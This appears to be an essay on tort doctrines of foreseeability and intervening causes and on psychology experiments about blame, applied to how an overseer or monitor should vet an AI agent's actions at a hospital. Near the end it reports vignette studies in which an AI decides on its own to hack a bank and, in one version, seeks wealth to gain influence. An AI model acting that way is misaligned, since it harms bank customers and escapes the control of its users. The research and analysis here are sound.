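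American courts have also sometimes interpreted foreseeability broadly. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell later, while people were removing the taxi, and killed a bystander. The court held that the death was foreseeable. Hardly any drivers think of such an outcome while driving, but it doesn't seem absurd once described.

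Andrews used a variation on this. He accepted that no one would expect a collision to injure somebody a block away, but argued that such an injury was easy to expect once there was an explosion. Under his test, a court starts from the unforeseen event and asks what might ordinarily follow. In the hospital example, it would start from a failed disk and unreadable backups. Anyone could predict lost records from there, but the overseer has to start much earlier, with a job that looks unused.

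What somebody should have foreseen also depends on what they knew or could have found out. Simonds describes an older English case in which a man washed a van in the street during a severe frost. The water would normally have run into a sewer 25 yards away, but ice had blocked the grating, so it spread across the road and froze. A horse slipped on the ice and broke its leg. The man was not liable, because there was no evidence that he knew about the blockage. The judge said it would have been different if the man had known, or had reasonable means of knowing.

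The hospital's overseer could probably have learned the backup test's purpose by asking the person who set it up. A court might therefore treat the harm as foreseeable even though the overseer never thought of it. A rule based on what people should have found out sets a higher standard than their stored decisions, which reflect only what they foresaw.

The people who decide these cases always hear how the harm happened before they judge whether anyone could have predicted it. In the *Wagon Mound* case, an Australian judge argued that an ordinary man would blame the fire on the spilled oil without hesitation. Simonds replied that the same man would probably have added that he would never have thought it possible. How much knowing the outcome distorts such judgments is a separate question for experiments.

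### How to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. The same accident can be described as lost records or as a patient getting the wrong drug because a disk failed in the sixth week. Most people would accept that deleting a backup test could lead to the first, but far fewer would have predicted the second.

The difference is partly arithmetic. The earlier example put the chance of a wrong drug at 1 in 243, because five things had to go wrong, each with a one-in-three chance. The first three are enough to lose the records, so the chance of losing them is 1 in 27. If the disk is equally likely to fail in any week of the year, the chance of a wrong drug following a failure in week six is about 1 in 12,600. Adding details to the description of an event can never make it more likely, so a defendant who is free to add them can make almost any accident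 look unforeseeable.

The Privy Council's test still has this problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a "kind" of damage. Simonds treated fire and fouling as different kinds. If he had asked whether the ship's operators could foresee that the oil would damage the wharf, they would have lost, because the oil had already fouled the slipways.

American courts have not settled on how specifically a harm must be foreseeable. Abungu reports a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi of how state courts use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists. Most asked whether the defendant could foresee the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they asked about a general class of risk, but often examined the particular facts to see whether they fitted the class. Only a handful consistently asked about a general range of harm. When deciding proximate cause, most courts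 look at the particular injury, and a claim may fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

### Foreseeability and AI agents

An AI developer can often say truthfully that nobody predicted the exact failure. Abungu imagines an agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies, and the developer argues that the error arose from a new and complex interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A court that requires the exact failure to have been predicted might dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

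Abungu wants courts to decide the duty question with a broad category instead. A developer would owe a duty for any personal injury that its autonomous agents cause through misuse, malfunction or misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what people intended. Abungu argues that developers choose powerful but opaque designs, so they should not benefit when the opacity makes a failure hard to predict. Abungu suggests that they could choose more transparent designs, such as decision trees, but accepts that these are often less accurate. This seems a fair argument about who should pay. But a decision tree could not do most of the tasks people want from an agent, so in practice the developer's choice is often whether to build the agent at all.

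Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, similarly argues that it should be enough for proximate cause that the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce. Companies know that AI systems may pursue goals that nobody gave them, even if they can't say what form the problem will take. If courts required companies to foresee the particular failure, they could use the unpredictability of their own products as a defence, and liability would do little to deter them.

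Describing harms too generally could make all of them foreseeable, since an agent might always malfunction and hurt somebody. Abungu considers a related objection from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries asks too much of people and is unlikely to make them more careful, because they can't guard against injuries they don't anticipate. Abungu replies that a broad description of the harm would only get the claim past the duty stage. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care, or that the particular harm was not a foreseeable result of its conduct.

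A monitor needs warnings that better distinguish risky actions from harmless ones. "An agent's mistake could injure a patient" applies equally to deleting an empty folder and deleting the backup test, so it doesn't help decide which deletion to block. "Removing this job could leave bad backups unnoticed" distinguishes the two, and it holds whichever week a disk fails. A useful warning needs about this level of detail, and writing one takes some knowledge of how the hospital's backups work.

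In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane asks who should be expected to foresee harm. Rane describes foreseeability as the ability to imagine a chain of cause and effect step by step, including how other people will react. People do this reasonably well for each other because they share experiences and common sense, but they do it badly for AI systems, which may sound human while behaving quite differently. In one of Rane's examples, an Anthropic experiment, the company's Claude model ran a small shop and stocked it with tungsten cubes. Developers could discover more of this strange behaviour by testing, but they have little incentive to look for it or publish what they find. Rane therefore wants responsibility to depend on what each party knew about the system and whether they acted responsibly on that knowledge.

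This is persuasive for harms that come from odd behaviour by the agent. The backup case is different, because deleting a job that looks unused isn't odd, and a human contractor might have done the same. The overseer failed to foresee how the hospital's systems would behave afterwards. The developer probably knew even less about those systems than the overseer did, so more testing of the agent by itself might not have revealed the danger.

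Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for liability when developers build and release general-purpose AI models. Negligence is flexible enough to cover systems with many uses, and it lets courts consider a risky activity's benefits to other people. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. The hospital's agent would probably meet neither condition, since it proposed a routine deletion and a person approved it.

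But Ramakrishnan also warns that relying on liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to do both. A company that studies a danger may be creating evidence that it could foresee the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough on its own, and calls for regulators or independent experts to check in advance that developers are examining and reducing the risks.

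### Harm from many small contributions

None of the cuts that the 200 agents made to the hospital's backup period is a but-for cause of the loss, which is a problem before proximate cause comes up. Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Many courts have therefore asked whether each fire was a substantial factor in the destruction.

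That phrase is little help when each contribution is half a percent of the total. Legal scholars have proposed a more exact test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that act.

The hospital needed a copy from before the damage, which meant one more than two weeks old. After 182 cuts of ten hours, the 90-day period is down to 14 days and 4 hours, which is just long enough. A 183rd cut brings it to 13 days and 18 hours, which is too short. Any 183 of the 200 cuts are therefore sufficient to make the period too short, and in a set of exactly 183, every cut is necessary. Each of the 200 cuts belongs to many such sets, so each counts as a cause, even though there were 17 more cuts than needed.

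Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)* takes a similar approach to harms that had more causes than were necessary to produce them, but section 36 excuses an actor whose contribution to such a harm was only trivial. If a ten-hour cut is trivial, the two sections together could excuse everyone who made one. This may not matter for the patient, because a single hospital ran all the agents and a court can treat their cuts together as the hospital's conduct. It would matter if the agents belonged to 200 companies sharing a storage system.

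Lior discusses another approach, market share liability, which some courts used in cases about DES. Doctors had given this drug to pregnant women, and it harmed some of their daughters many years later. The daughters often couldn't prove which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took, so these courts divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. Lior suggests using this approach for AI harms that stay hidden for years, but acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend it. Market share liability deals with missing evidence about who caused an injury, so it wouldn't resolve the difficulty at the hospital, where the logs might identify every agent and every cut.

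All these methods can assign responsibility for an accumulated harm, but only once the total is known. A court can count the cuts because the records are already gone and somebody has traced the loss to the shortened backup period. An overseer reviewing the hundredth cut could not have used any of these methods to see that it was different from the first.

### Sharing out losses and preventing them

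Most of these limits make sense for deciding who should pay for harm that has already happened. Simonds stressed that liability for negligence rests on the consequences rather than the act, and that nobody is liable until somebody has suffered damage. It would be harsh to ruin a person over a moment's carelessness that had freakish results. New York's fire rule has a similar defence, since each neighbour can insure one house, while paying for every house burned by a single spark might bankrupt a railroad.

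But the fire rule can also lead to too little prevention. Suppose a railroad's sparks have a 1% chance each year of starting a fire that would destroy ten houses worth $20,000 each. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so a spark guard costing $1,000 a year is worth buying. If the railroad must pay for only the first house, it expects to pay $200 a year, and it will not buy the guard if it cares only about its own costs.

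Grady argues that any limit on the scope of liability increases negligent behaviour. If the railroad in *Palsgraf* had to pay for every consequence of helping people onto moving trains, it would take more care when doing so. For an economist, then, the reason for limiting liability can't be the same as the reason for imposing it. Grady thinks the most likely reason for the limits is to prevent the collateral damage that liability itself would do.

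A veto doesn't bankrupt anyone or brand anyone a wrongdoer. Blocking the removal of the backup test costs the hospital about $50 in disk space. A court's reasons for not tracing the harm past the first step therefore give an overseer no reason to ignore later steps. An overseer who leaves out harms for which the hospital would not be liable will allow actions that are worth blocking.

Breach is the part of negligence law closest to an overseer's decision, because there the court asks whether somebody took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula makes the same comparison as the overseer's rule, q × L > c, with c as the burden of taking a precaution. It also uses the risk as it stood when the decision was made. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they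 were equally negligent, and anyone who could have stopped them from driving would have had the same reason to stop both.

Looking forward also removes much of the difficulty about description. The 1-in-12,600 chance of a wrong drug after a failure in week six is one of 52 such chances, one for each week of the year, which together come to 1 in 243 again. An overseer who adds up every route to the harm gets the same total however finely a description divides them.

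In deciding breach, a court judges people by the information that was reasonably apparent before the accident, Grady explains, because it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring what they could not have known. A monitor meant to prevent harm doesn't need this limit. If it can find out that the backup test is the hospital's only protection against bad backups, it should use that information, whether or not a reasonable overseer would have known.

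## Intervening acts in law

If the patient sued, the hospital might try to shift responsibility to the technician who closed the warning, or to the extortionist who encrypted the records. In law, an intervening act is an act or event that follows the first actor's conduct and helps cause the harm. It is called a superseding cause if it relieves the first actor of responsibility. Courts have often disagreed about which intervening acts do this, even in similar cases.

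### An air rifle and a tin of dynamite caps

A few days before Christmas 1924, thirteen-year-old Richard Kevans bought an air rifle and ammunition from a New York shopkeeper named Markowitz. State law made it a crime to sell either to anyone under sixteen. Richard's mother sent him back for a refund, which Markowitz refused, so she hid the gun, intending to keep it from Richard until he was older. He found it the following June. He and a friend of the same age took it to a neighbour's cellar and shot at a paper target that hung over an opening in the door. One of the friend's shots went through the target and hit Charles Henningsen, a seven-year-old who was playing on the steps outside. Charles lost the sight of his left eye.

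In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), Judge Sherman ordered the shopkeeper to pay Charles $20,000 and his father $3,000, even though another boy had fired the shot six months after the sale. Legislators had passed the law to prevent this kind of accident, and anyone who sells a gun to one boy should expect other boys to use it.

The mother's role was harder to assess. Sherman considered a test from the Harvard professor Joseph Beale, under which a court stops following a defendant's "active force" once it has come to rest in a position of apparent safety. He decided that the force had never come to rest, because Richard still wanted the gun and his mother's attempt to keep it from him had failed. Sherman also objected that, under the shopkeeper's argument, anyone who illegally sold a gun to a child would escape liability as soon as a parent found out.

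The Arkansas Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Pittsburg Reduction Company v. Horton* (1908). A mining company's foreman had apparently thrown away dynamite caps, thinking they were empty, beside a track that children followed to school. Charlie Copple, who was about ten, took them home and played with them for a week. When he left them on the floor, his mother put them away. He then took them to school and traded them to thirteen-year-old Jack Horton for writing paper. Jack was picking the dirt out of one with a match when it exploded, and he lost his hand.

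A jury awarded Jack $2,000, but the court overturned the award. Charlie's mother said she hadn't known what the caps were. The judges thought she had at least known they were shells for some kind of explosive, since the family lived near the mines and her husband worked for a mining company. They concluded that she had broken the connection between the foreman's carelessness and the injury by letting Charlie keep the caps.

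Sherman knew about this case and thought his own was different, because one mother had given permission and the other had tried to stop her son. That may be a fair reason to treat the two defendants differently afterwards. But a shopkeeper deciding whether to sell a rifle to a child doesn't know how the child's mother will respond, so the distinction can't help him decide.

Courts have been more reluctant to excuse a defendant because of what a child did. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Waggoner*, the Arkansas court cited the dynamite case but ruled that a ten-year-old's lighting a match near an alcohol barrel would not excuse a railway that had carelessly left the barrel on a station platform. *Negligence-Proximate Cause-Intervening Act of Child* (Gaskell, 1950) describes a New York case in which a thirteen-year-old climbed a fairground fence and took home an explosive,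 which injured his seven-year-old brother the next day. The court upheld a verdict for the injured boy, though two judges dissented. A parent's involvement doesn't always help the defendant either. In the New York Supreme Court's *Sickles v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1957), the judge did not accept that selling the gun to the child's parent excused the shop.

### Which later acts usually supersede

Ordinary natural events and ordinary carelessness by others usually leave the first actor responsible. A person who carelessly starts a fire is liable when a normal wind spreads it, and a person who leaves an unlit car on a highway is liable when an inattentive driver hits it. Deliberate wrongdoing by someone else more often relieves the first actor of responsibility. In one nineteenth-century case, a town had left a dangerous hole in the ground, somebody carelessly forced a passer-by into it, and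 the court held the town responsible. In a similar case where somebody pushed the victim on purpose, the court did not hold the town responsible.

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) traces this pattern through a standard American treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*. Courts are especially reluctant to treat a rescue as a superseding cause. Someone who puts others in danger usually remains liable if a rescuer gets hurt, or if a careless rescuer hurts somebody else, unless the rescue was "utterly foolhardy". So if a technician damaged the hospital's disk in a hurried attempt to save the records, the hospital would probably remain liable.

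A driver who breaks someone's hip is also liable for the further harm if a doctor treats the fracture carelessly, because doctors sometimes make mistakes. But the driver is not liable if a nurse deliberately gives the patient a fatal dose of morphine, or attacks the patient out of revenge. If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug from memory because the records were gone, that would probably count as an ordinary mistake.

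If someone is injured through another person's carelessness and later dies by suicide, courts usually treat the suicide as a superseding cause if it was a free choice, but not if the injury left the person unable to understand or control what they were doing. When the original wrong was deliberate and serious, such as blackmail or torture, courts have held the wrongdoer responsible even for a freely chosen suicide.

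A later crime generally relieves a careless person of liability, but not when that person's job was to guard against that crime. In a 1921 Virginia case, a train conductor forgot to stop at a station and let an eighteen-year-old woman off half a mile away at night. Two men raped her as she walked back along the tracks. The court held the railroad liable because the risk of such an attack was what made its conduct careless. For the same reason, a hotel that carelessly leaves its safe unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the thief.

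Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies the harm-within-the-risk test whether a natural force or another person's independent act also contributed to the harm. Reviewing Knobe and Shapiro's article in Jotwell, the legal scholar Anthony Sebok notes that the Restatement's commentary describes superseding cause as declining in importance. One reason is that courts now commonly divide damages between wrongdoers. A court that can make the technician's employer pay 30% has less need to decide whether the technician's carelessness relieves everyone else of liability.

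### Hart and Honoré's two principles

The best-known explanation of the pattern comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who thought that judges rely on the same ideas about causes as everyone else. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, calls their two main principles abnormality and choice. The abnormality principle is that people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events. They blame a house fire on a short circuit and not on the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. The choice principle is that a free, deliberate and informed act that exploits an existing situation breaks the causal connection with whatever came before.

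Hart and Honoré gave the example of a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. People would say the stranger caused the fire, but if a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say the man with the cigarette caused it.

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people use words, which is an obvious weakness. Critics suspected that they had only described how lawyers talk. Summers thinks the critics were right about the method but that the conclusions have held up fairly well, since psychologists have now found both effects in experiments.

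Ordinary carelessness is a more serious problem for Hart and Honoré. A careless doctor acts freely, so the choice principle seems to imply that the doctor's mistake should break the causal chain, but courts usually say it does not. Hart and Honoré replied that a careless act isn't voluntary in their sense, because the person doesn't intend the harm. They then had to explain why gross carelessness sometimes does break the chain, as it did when a surgeon confused two patients and operated on the wrong side of a railroad worker's groin. They said such conduct is so abnormal that it resembles the unpredictable behaviour of an animal. Knobe and Shapiro find this contrived, because the careless doctor was not sleepwalking and serious stupidity is "all too human".

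Another objection, from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, is that courts are often interested in departures from what people should do, which may differ from what they usually do. If every department at the hospital deletes old jobs without checking their purpose, deleting one that way is normal but may still be careless. Summers thinks a revised version of the theory can handle this, because ordinary people also treat breaking a rule as abnormal, even when everybody breaks it.

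### Formalists and realists

Lawyers have long disagreed about what judges are doing when they call one act the proximate cause. Formalists think judges are identifying a fact about the world, which they then use to decide who should pay. Legal realists think judges first decide who should pay and then use the words "proximate cause" to justify the decision.

The air rifle case gives the realists some support. Beale had discussed almost the same situation and thought that once an explosive reached an adult, the defendant was no longer responsible for what a child later did with it. Sherman used Beale's test to reach the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the test didn't decide the case. More likely, he ruled as he did because he thought a man who knowingly sold a gun to a child, and then gave false evidence about it, ought to pay.

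But realism has trouble explaining cases where somebody plainly caused a harm and doesn't have to pay. Some states have barred negligence claims between close relatives. If a drunk driver in one of those states runs over his wife, he may owe her nothing, but no judge would deny that his driving was the proximate cause of her injuries.

Formalists have the reverse difficulty, because the wrongness of an act affects whether courts call it a cause. The hole was the same whether somebody pushed the victim into it deliberately or by accident. The philosopher Michael Moore accepts that judges take wrongness into account, but thinks they are making an understandable mistake by counting blame twice.

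Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, gives a newer defence of treating proximate cause as a matter of causation. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab somebody, the stabber is closer to the injury, because the first person contributed only through what the second did. Abrams thinks courts should start from the injury, trace its causes backwards, and stop once they find people who can bear the whole responsibility. In the hospital case, a court would reach the extortionist well before the deleted backup test, and might stop there. An overseer can't use this method, because it starts from an injury and none has happened yet.

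### Knobe and Shapiro's model

Knobe and Shapiro think that both sides go wrong by treating "moral judgment" as a single thing. In their model, people make one moral judgment before they decide what caused the harm and a different one afterwards:

1. They judge whether each act broke a norm, meaning that it was unusual or wrong. In the air rifle case, selling the gun to a thirteen-year-old was clearly wrong, while hiding it badly was at most careless.
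2. They use this to judge which act caused the harm. The sale was at least as abnormal as the poor hiding place, so the sale remains a cause.
3. They use the causal judgment to decide who should be liable, which in this case was Markowitz.

The judgment in the first step concerns only the act itself, so the drunk driver can be the cause of his wife's injuries without being liable for them.

To get from the first step to the second, they use a formula by the philosopher Thomas Icard and colleagues. It assumes that people readily imagine normal things happening and less readily imagine abnormal ones. Let n₁ be the normality of the first act and n₂ the normality of the later one, each between 0 and 1. When people imagine the first act not happening, they ask whether the harm needed it. When they imagine it happening, they ask whether it would have been enough for the harm even if other things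 had been different. If the harm required both acts, the answer to the first question is always yes, and the answer to the second depends on how readily people imagine the later act. The strength of each as a cause is then:

first act: (1 − n₁) + n₁n₂

later act: (1 − n₂) + n₁n₂

Subtracting the first act's causal strength from the later act's leaves n₁ − n₂, so the later act is the stronger cause exactly when it is less normal than the first. A less normal later act also makes the first seem a weaker cause, because n₁n₂ falls as n₂ falls. This gives Knobe and Shapiro's rule that, where the harm required both acts, the later one supersedes the first only if it is more abnormal.

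The rule fits most of the treatise's categories. A careless doctor is no worse than the careless driver who put the patient in hospital, so the doctor's mistake doesn't supersede. A nurse who kills the patient on purpose is much worse than the driver, so the killing does supersede. Rescue is admirable, so even a rather careless rescuer rarely behaves worse than the person who created the danger. The rule fits the suicide cases only if people still regard suicide as a moral wrong, worse than carelessness but not as bad as torture. People who regard it as a tragedy rather than a wrong would presumably judge these cases differently.

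Knobe and Shapiro suggest that the law has good reason to care about normality. Nobody can prepare for everything, so a reasonable person considers what is likely to happen. They also think it would be unfair to make people guard against serious wrongdoing by others. For example, drivers should leave room in case the car in front brakes suddenly, but they don't have to bulletproof their cars.

### Where the model fits badly

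Knobe and Shapiro admit that their rule gives the wrong answer for the unlocked safe and for the woman the conductor let off in the wrong place, because theft and rape are far more abnormal than carelessness. They propose an exception for people who have a duty to protect others against that kind of wrong. They reason that anyone who thinks about a person whose job is to lock a safe will naturally imagine a thief. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that no experiment had yet tested it.

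The rule also fails for coincidences. In a 1922 Minnesota case, a defective coupling let a train come apart, and a brakeman fell and injured himself while repairing it. His fall was less abnormal than the railroad's carelessness, so the rule would make the railroad liable. The court held that it wasn't, because otherwise the railroad would have to insure the brakeman against every slip until the train was moving again. Knobe and Shapiro treat this as a policy exception. Sebok thinks the harm-within-the-risk test handles such cases much better. If an adult carelessly gives a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's toe, the adult is not liable for the broken toe, because the danger of loaded guns is that they go off. Comparing how abnormal the two events are doesn't explain this result, because children often drop things.

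Another difficulty is deciding which sort of abnormality counts. Courts have held the owner of a carelessly uncleaned oil tank liable when lightning struck it, even though such a strike is extremely unusual and so would seem to be a superseding cause, which would relieve the owner of liability. Knobe and Shapiro's explanation is that lightning isn't morally abnormal, but their theory says people combine the unusual and the wrong into a single sense of what is normal. If they can choose which of the two to rely on in each case, the theory becomes much harder to refute.

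The dynamite case shows the same problem. One could argue that letting a child play with explosive shells is worse than throwing away shells that look empty, so the mother's act should supersede, or that she was no more careless than the foreman, so it should not. In a footnote, Knobe and Shapiro describe her as not having recognised the caps, although the judges thought she knew more than that. Their description makes the court's decision harder to explain with their rule.

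### Is legal causation really common sense?

British judges have often said that the law judges causation as ordinary people do. Lord Wright wrote in 1942 that the law should understand causation as "the man in the street" would. Summers takes such statements seriously but thought in 2018 that it was too early to tell whether they were true. Researchers first had to find out how ordinary people judge causes and then compare the results with a large number of decisions. Knobe and Shapiro have since begun that comparison. They followed a treatise whose authors disagreed with them, which reduced the risk of choosing cases that suited their view. But they used only one treatise, and they decided for themselves how abnormal each act was after reading how the case came out. Their comparison would be more convincing if people who didn't know the outcomes had rated the acts.

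Even a close match between law and common sense might not be good for the courts. Psychologists disagree about why wrongdoing makes an act seem more of a cause. One explanation is that people easily imagine the wrongdoer behaving properly. Another is that they want to blame the wrongdoer and adjust their view of the cause to fit. Summers points out that if the second is right, a judge who relies on common sense might be swayed without noticing by factors such as a person's background or how likeable they seem as a witness. A monitor trained on human decisions might learn the same biases, and there would be no written reasons to check for them.

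### Software and the people who use it

Technology companies have argued that a user's wrongdoing relieves them of responsibility. Abrams describes a case about Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which let users display their speed on a photo or video. In 2015 Christal McGee, who reportedly told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 miles an hour and post it, crashed into Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour and severely injured him. The app had warned users not to "Snap and drive". The trial court dismissed Maynard's claim against the company, partly on the ground that McGee's criminal driving had broken the causal chain. In 2022 Georgia's Supreme Court sent the case back because a prudent manufacturer might have foreseen that the design would lead to harm of this kind. One dissenting judge thought the criminal nature of her speeding should matter. Claims that a chatbot contributed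 to a user's suicide raise the same question in a harder form. Under the traditional rule, a company that was merely careless could argue that the suicide superseded its carelessness as the cause of death. The family's best reply might be that the company had a duty to protect vulnerable users from suicide.

### The disk, the technician and the extortionist

For the hospital, the model's prediction depends on who sent the records beyond recovery and on how people regard the original deletion. A court considers intervening acts only after deciding that somebody was careless. An overseer has made no such decision, and probably sees the deletion as ordinary tidying. To show how much this matters, suppose that a careless deletion has a normality of 0.6 and a routine one 0.9, while the disk failure has 0.8, the technician's carelessness 0.6 and the extortion 0.1. These numbers are invented, and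 the calculation leaves out the software update and the doctor. The formula then gives these causal strengths:

| Later event | Deletion seen as careless: deletion / later event | Deletion seen as routine: deletion / later event |
|---|---|---|
| Disk failure | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.92 |
| Careless technician | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.94 |
| Extortionist | 0.46 / 0.96 | 0.19 / 0.99 |

If people think the deletion was careless, only the extortionist's act supersedes it as the cause of the harm. The disk failure doesn't, because disks wear out and nobody did anything wrong. The technician's act doesn't either, because closing a warning unread is about as careless as deleting a backup test without finding out what it does. If people think the deletion was routine tidying, all three supersede it, including the disk failure, which is at least less common than tidying.

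The protective-duty exception could change the result in the extortionist case. Hospitals keep backups partly to recover from attacks like this one, and the deleted job tested whether the backups would open. Someone who knows that would probably see deleting the job as similar to leaving the safe unlocked, and would hold the hospital responsible despite the crime. The harm-within-the-risk test leads to the same result, though neither rule helps an overseer who doesn't know what the job was for.

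The extortionist's guilt makes no difference to the overseer's decision. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hospital will lose records worth $1 million in an attack justifies spending $50 to keep the backup test.

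## Experiments on how people assign cause and blame along a chain

An overseer might treat the extortionist as a court would, and give too little weight to an earlier act that made the crime more damaging. To study whether ordinary people think this way, psychologists usually ask participants to read vignettes, which are short stories about a harm, and rate how far each character caused the harm and how much blame each deserves. Participants don't decide whether to veto an action, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about overseers. But they can separate factors that real cases mix together, such as how late a person acted, what they intended and whether they broke a rule.

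### Acting first or last

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites a 2014 experiment about two office workers, Alice and Zoe. Unknown to anyone, their company's central computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. When both women logged in at nine o'clock, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, 44% named only the later one and 40% still named both. Both women had done the same thing, so acting last was enough to make one seem more of a cause to some participants.

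A broken rule could outweigh the order in which people acted. In another version, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that somebody would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke the rule by logging in at 9:00, and Alice logged in at 9:30. Of the participants, 63% named Zoe alone and 15% named Alice alone.

The experimenters also varied the result. When two simultaneous logins deleted important customer emails, and neither woman had broken a rule, 43% of participants said that neither had caused it, compared with 11% for the harmless email. They suggested that people are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for a bad result that nobody intended or foresaw. People could easily see the hospital's lost records as bad luck of this kind.

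In the version with the careless technician, these findings all suggest that people would blame the technician rather than the deletion of the backup test. The agent acted first and broke no rule, while the technician acted later and should have read the warning.

### Giving an order and carrying it out

In some chains, unlike those involving Alice's login and the removed backup test, the first person does harm by getting somebody else to act. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, studied this with a story based loosely on a real criminal case. Adam meets Ben and gives him detailed instructions for attacking Veronica. Three days later Ben attacks her, and she dies.

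Ninety people rated each man from 0 to 100. Ben averaged 89.9 as a cause of the death and 91.0 for blame, while Adam averaged 75.0 and 83.4, according to *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment. The law generally treats a person who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer, so these participants were more lenient towards Adam than a court would be.

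The researchers then tested a longer chain, in which Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down a flight of stairs. Participants rated both men lower on causation, blame and deserved punishment than when the attack killed her directly, but the reduction was modest. In the 2024 report, which covered 99 people, the average ratings for both men stayed above 75 on every measure of responsibility and punishment.

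Adam's intention had a clearer effect on how people compared the two men. In another experiment, with 136 people, the researchers varied whether each man wanted Veronica dead. When Adam had ordered a killing, people rated him and Ben about equally as causes, at 88.9 and 91.8. When he had only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, Adam's rating was 80.3 and Ben's was 95.4. After further experiments, Cheung and colleagues concluded that intention affected judgments more than closeness to the harm did. They also found that people blamed Ben less when Adam had intended the death.

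Intention can also matter when people act independently. In a 2008 experiment by Lagnado and Shelley Channon, participants rated intentional acts, and acts with foreseeable results, as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones. Other researchers have found that the first person's intentions usually make little difference when the second person acts independently. This disagreement doesn't affect the hospital case, because the agent had no harmful intention. The extortionist intended harm and acted later, so people would probably rate the extortionist as far more causal and blameworthy than the agent.

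### An AI that carries out the harm

Carro and Lagnado studied causal chains that include an AI. In their first study, 50 people in Britain and the United States read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks a powerful AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4, compared with 42.2 for Brown. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 versus 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the harm (67.9 versus 38.1).

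The AI acted last, broke the law and chose the harmful method. Any of these could explain the difference, but participants more often cited the last two in their written explanations. About 26% of their comments concerned intention or foreseeability, 20% the AI's autonomy, and 18% a broken norm.

A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown explicitly tells it to break into the accounts, and the ratings reverse, with 82.0 for Brown and 62.2 for the AI. The AI still acts last, so its position in the chain can't be the main reason for its high rating in the first study. This also differs from the result for Adam and Ben, where people rated Ben, who carried out the order, as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as a tool under human control, whereas Ben could have refused.

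Autonomy may not fully explain the ratings, because the versions differed in other ways. When Brown ordered the hack, he had done something wrong, and the vignette called him "a malicious user". In the version where he only asked for money, he had done nothing wrong and the AI had committed a crime. The AI's high ratings may therefore not carry over to an agent that deletes a job that looks unused. A better test for the hospital case would have the AI freely choose an ordinary method that later caused harm.

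In a third version, the AI chooses the goal as well as the method. Brown only tells it about his political projects and his wish to raise money for a campaign. The AI decides that wealth would increase its influence on society, and hacks the bank. This extra freedom barely changed the AI's causal rating, which was 78.1, compared with 79.5 when Brown had asked for money. Participants still gave Brown 48.0, though he hadn't asked the AI to do anything.

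### An AI that advises while a human acts

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking. Another 160 people took part, and Carro and Lagnado compared their answers with those from the second study. These are the average causal ratings for a human and an AI in the same role:

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack the bank | 82.0 | 56.3 |
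| Hacks the bank as instructed | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Only tells the other to make money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack the bank to make money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

People rated the human as more of a cause than the AI in every role, although their acts were the same. The lowest rating in the table is for an AI that gave a person a harmless goal, which the person then chose to reach by committing a crime. Even an AI that explicitly told a person to rob a bank was rated only 56.3.

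This matters because many AI systems advise people instead of acting themselves. Suppose the hospital's agent can only recommend changes, and an administrator follows its advice to delete the backup test. If the ratings carry over to this case, people would see the administrator as the main cause. Someone checking the agent's advice might then let it through because the administrator will make the decision. The administrator might follow it because the agent has examined the whole storage system. In that case, nobody would find out what the test was for.

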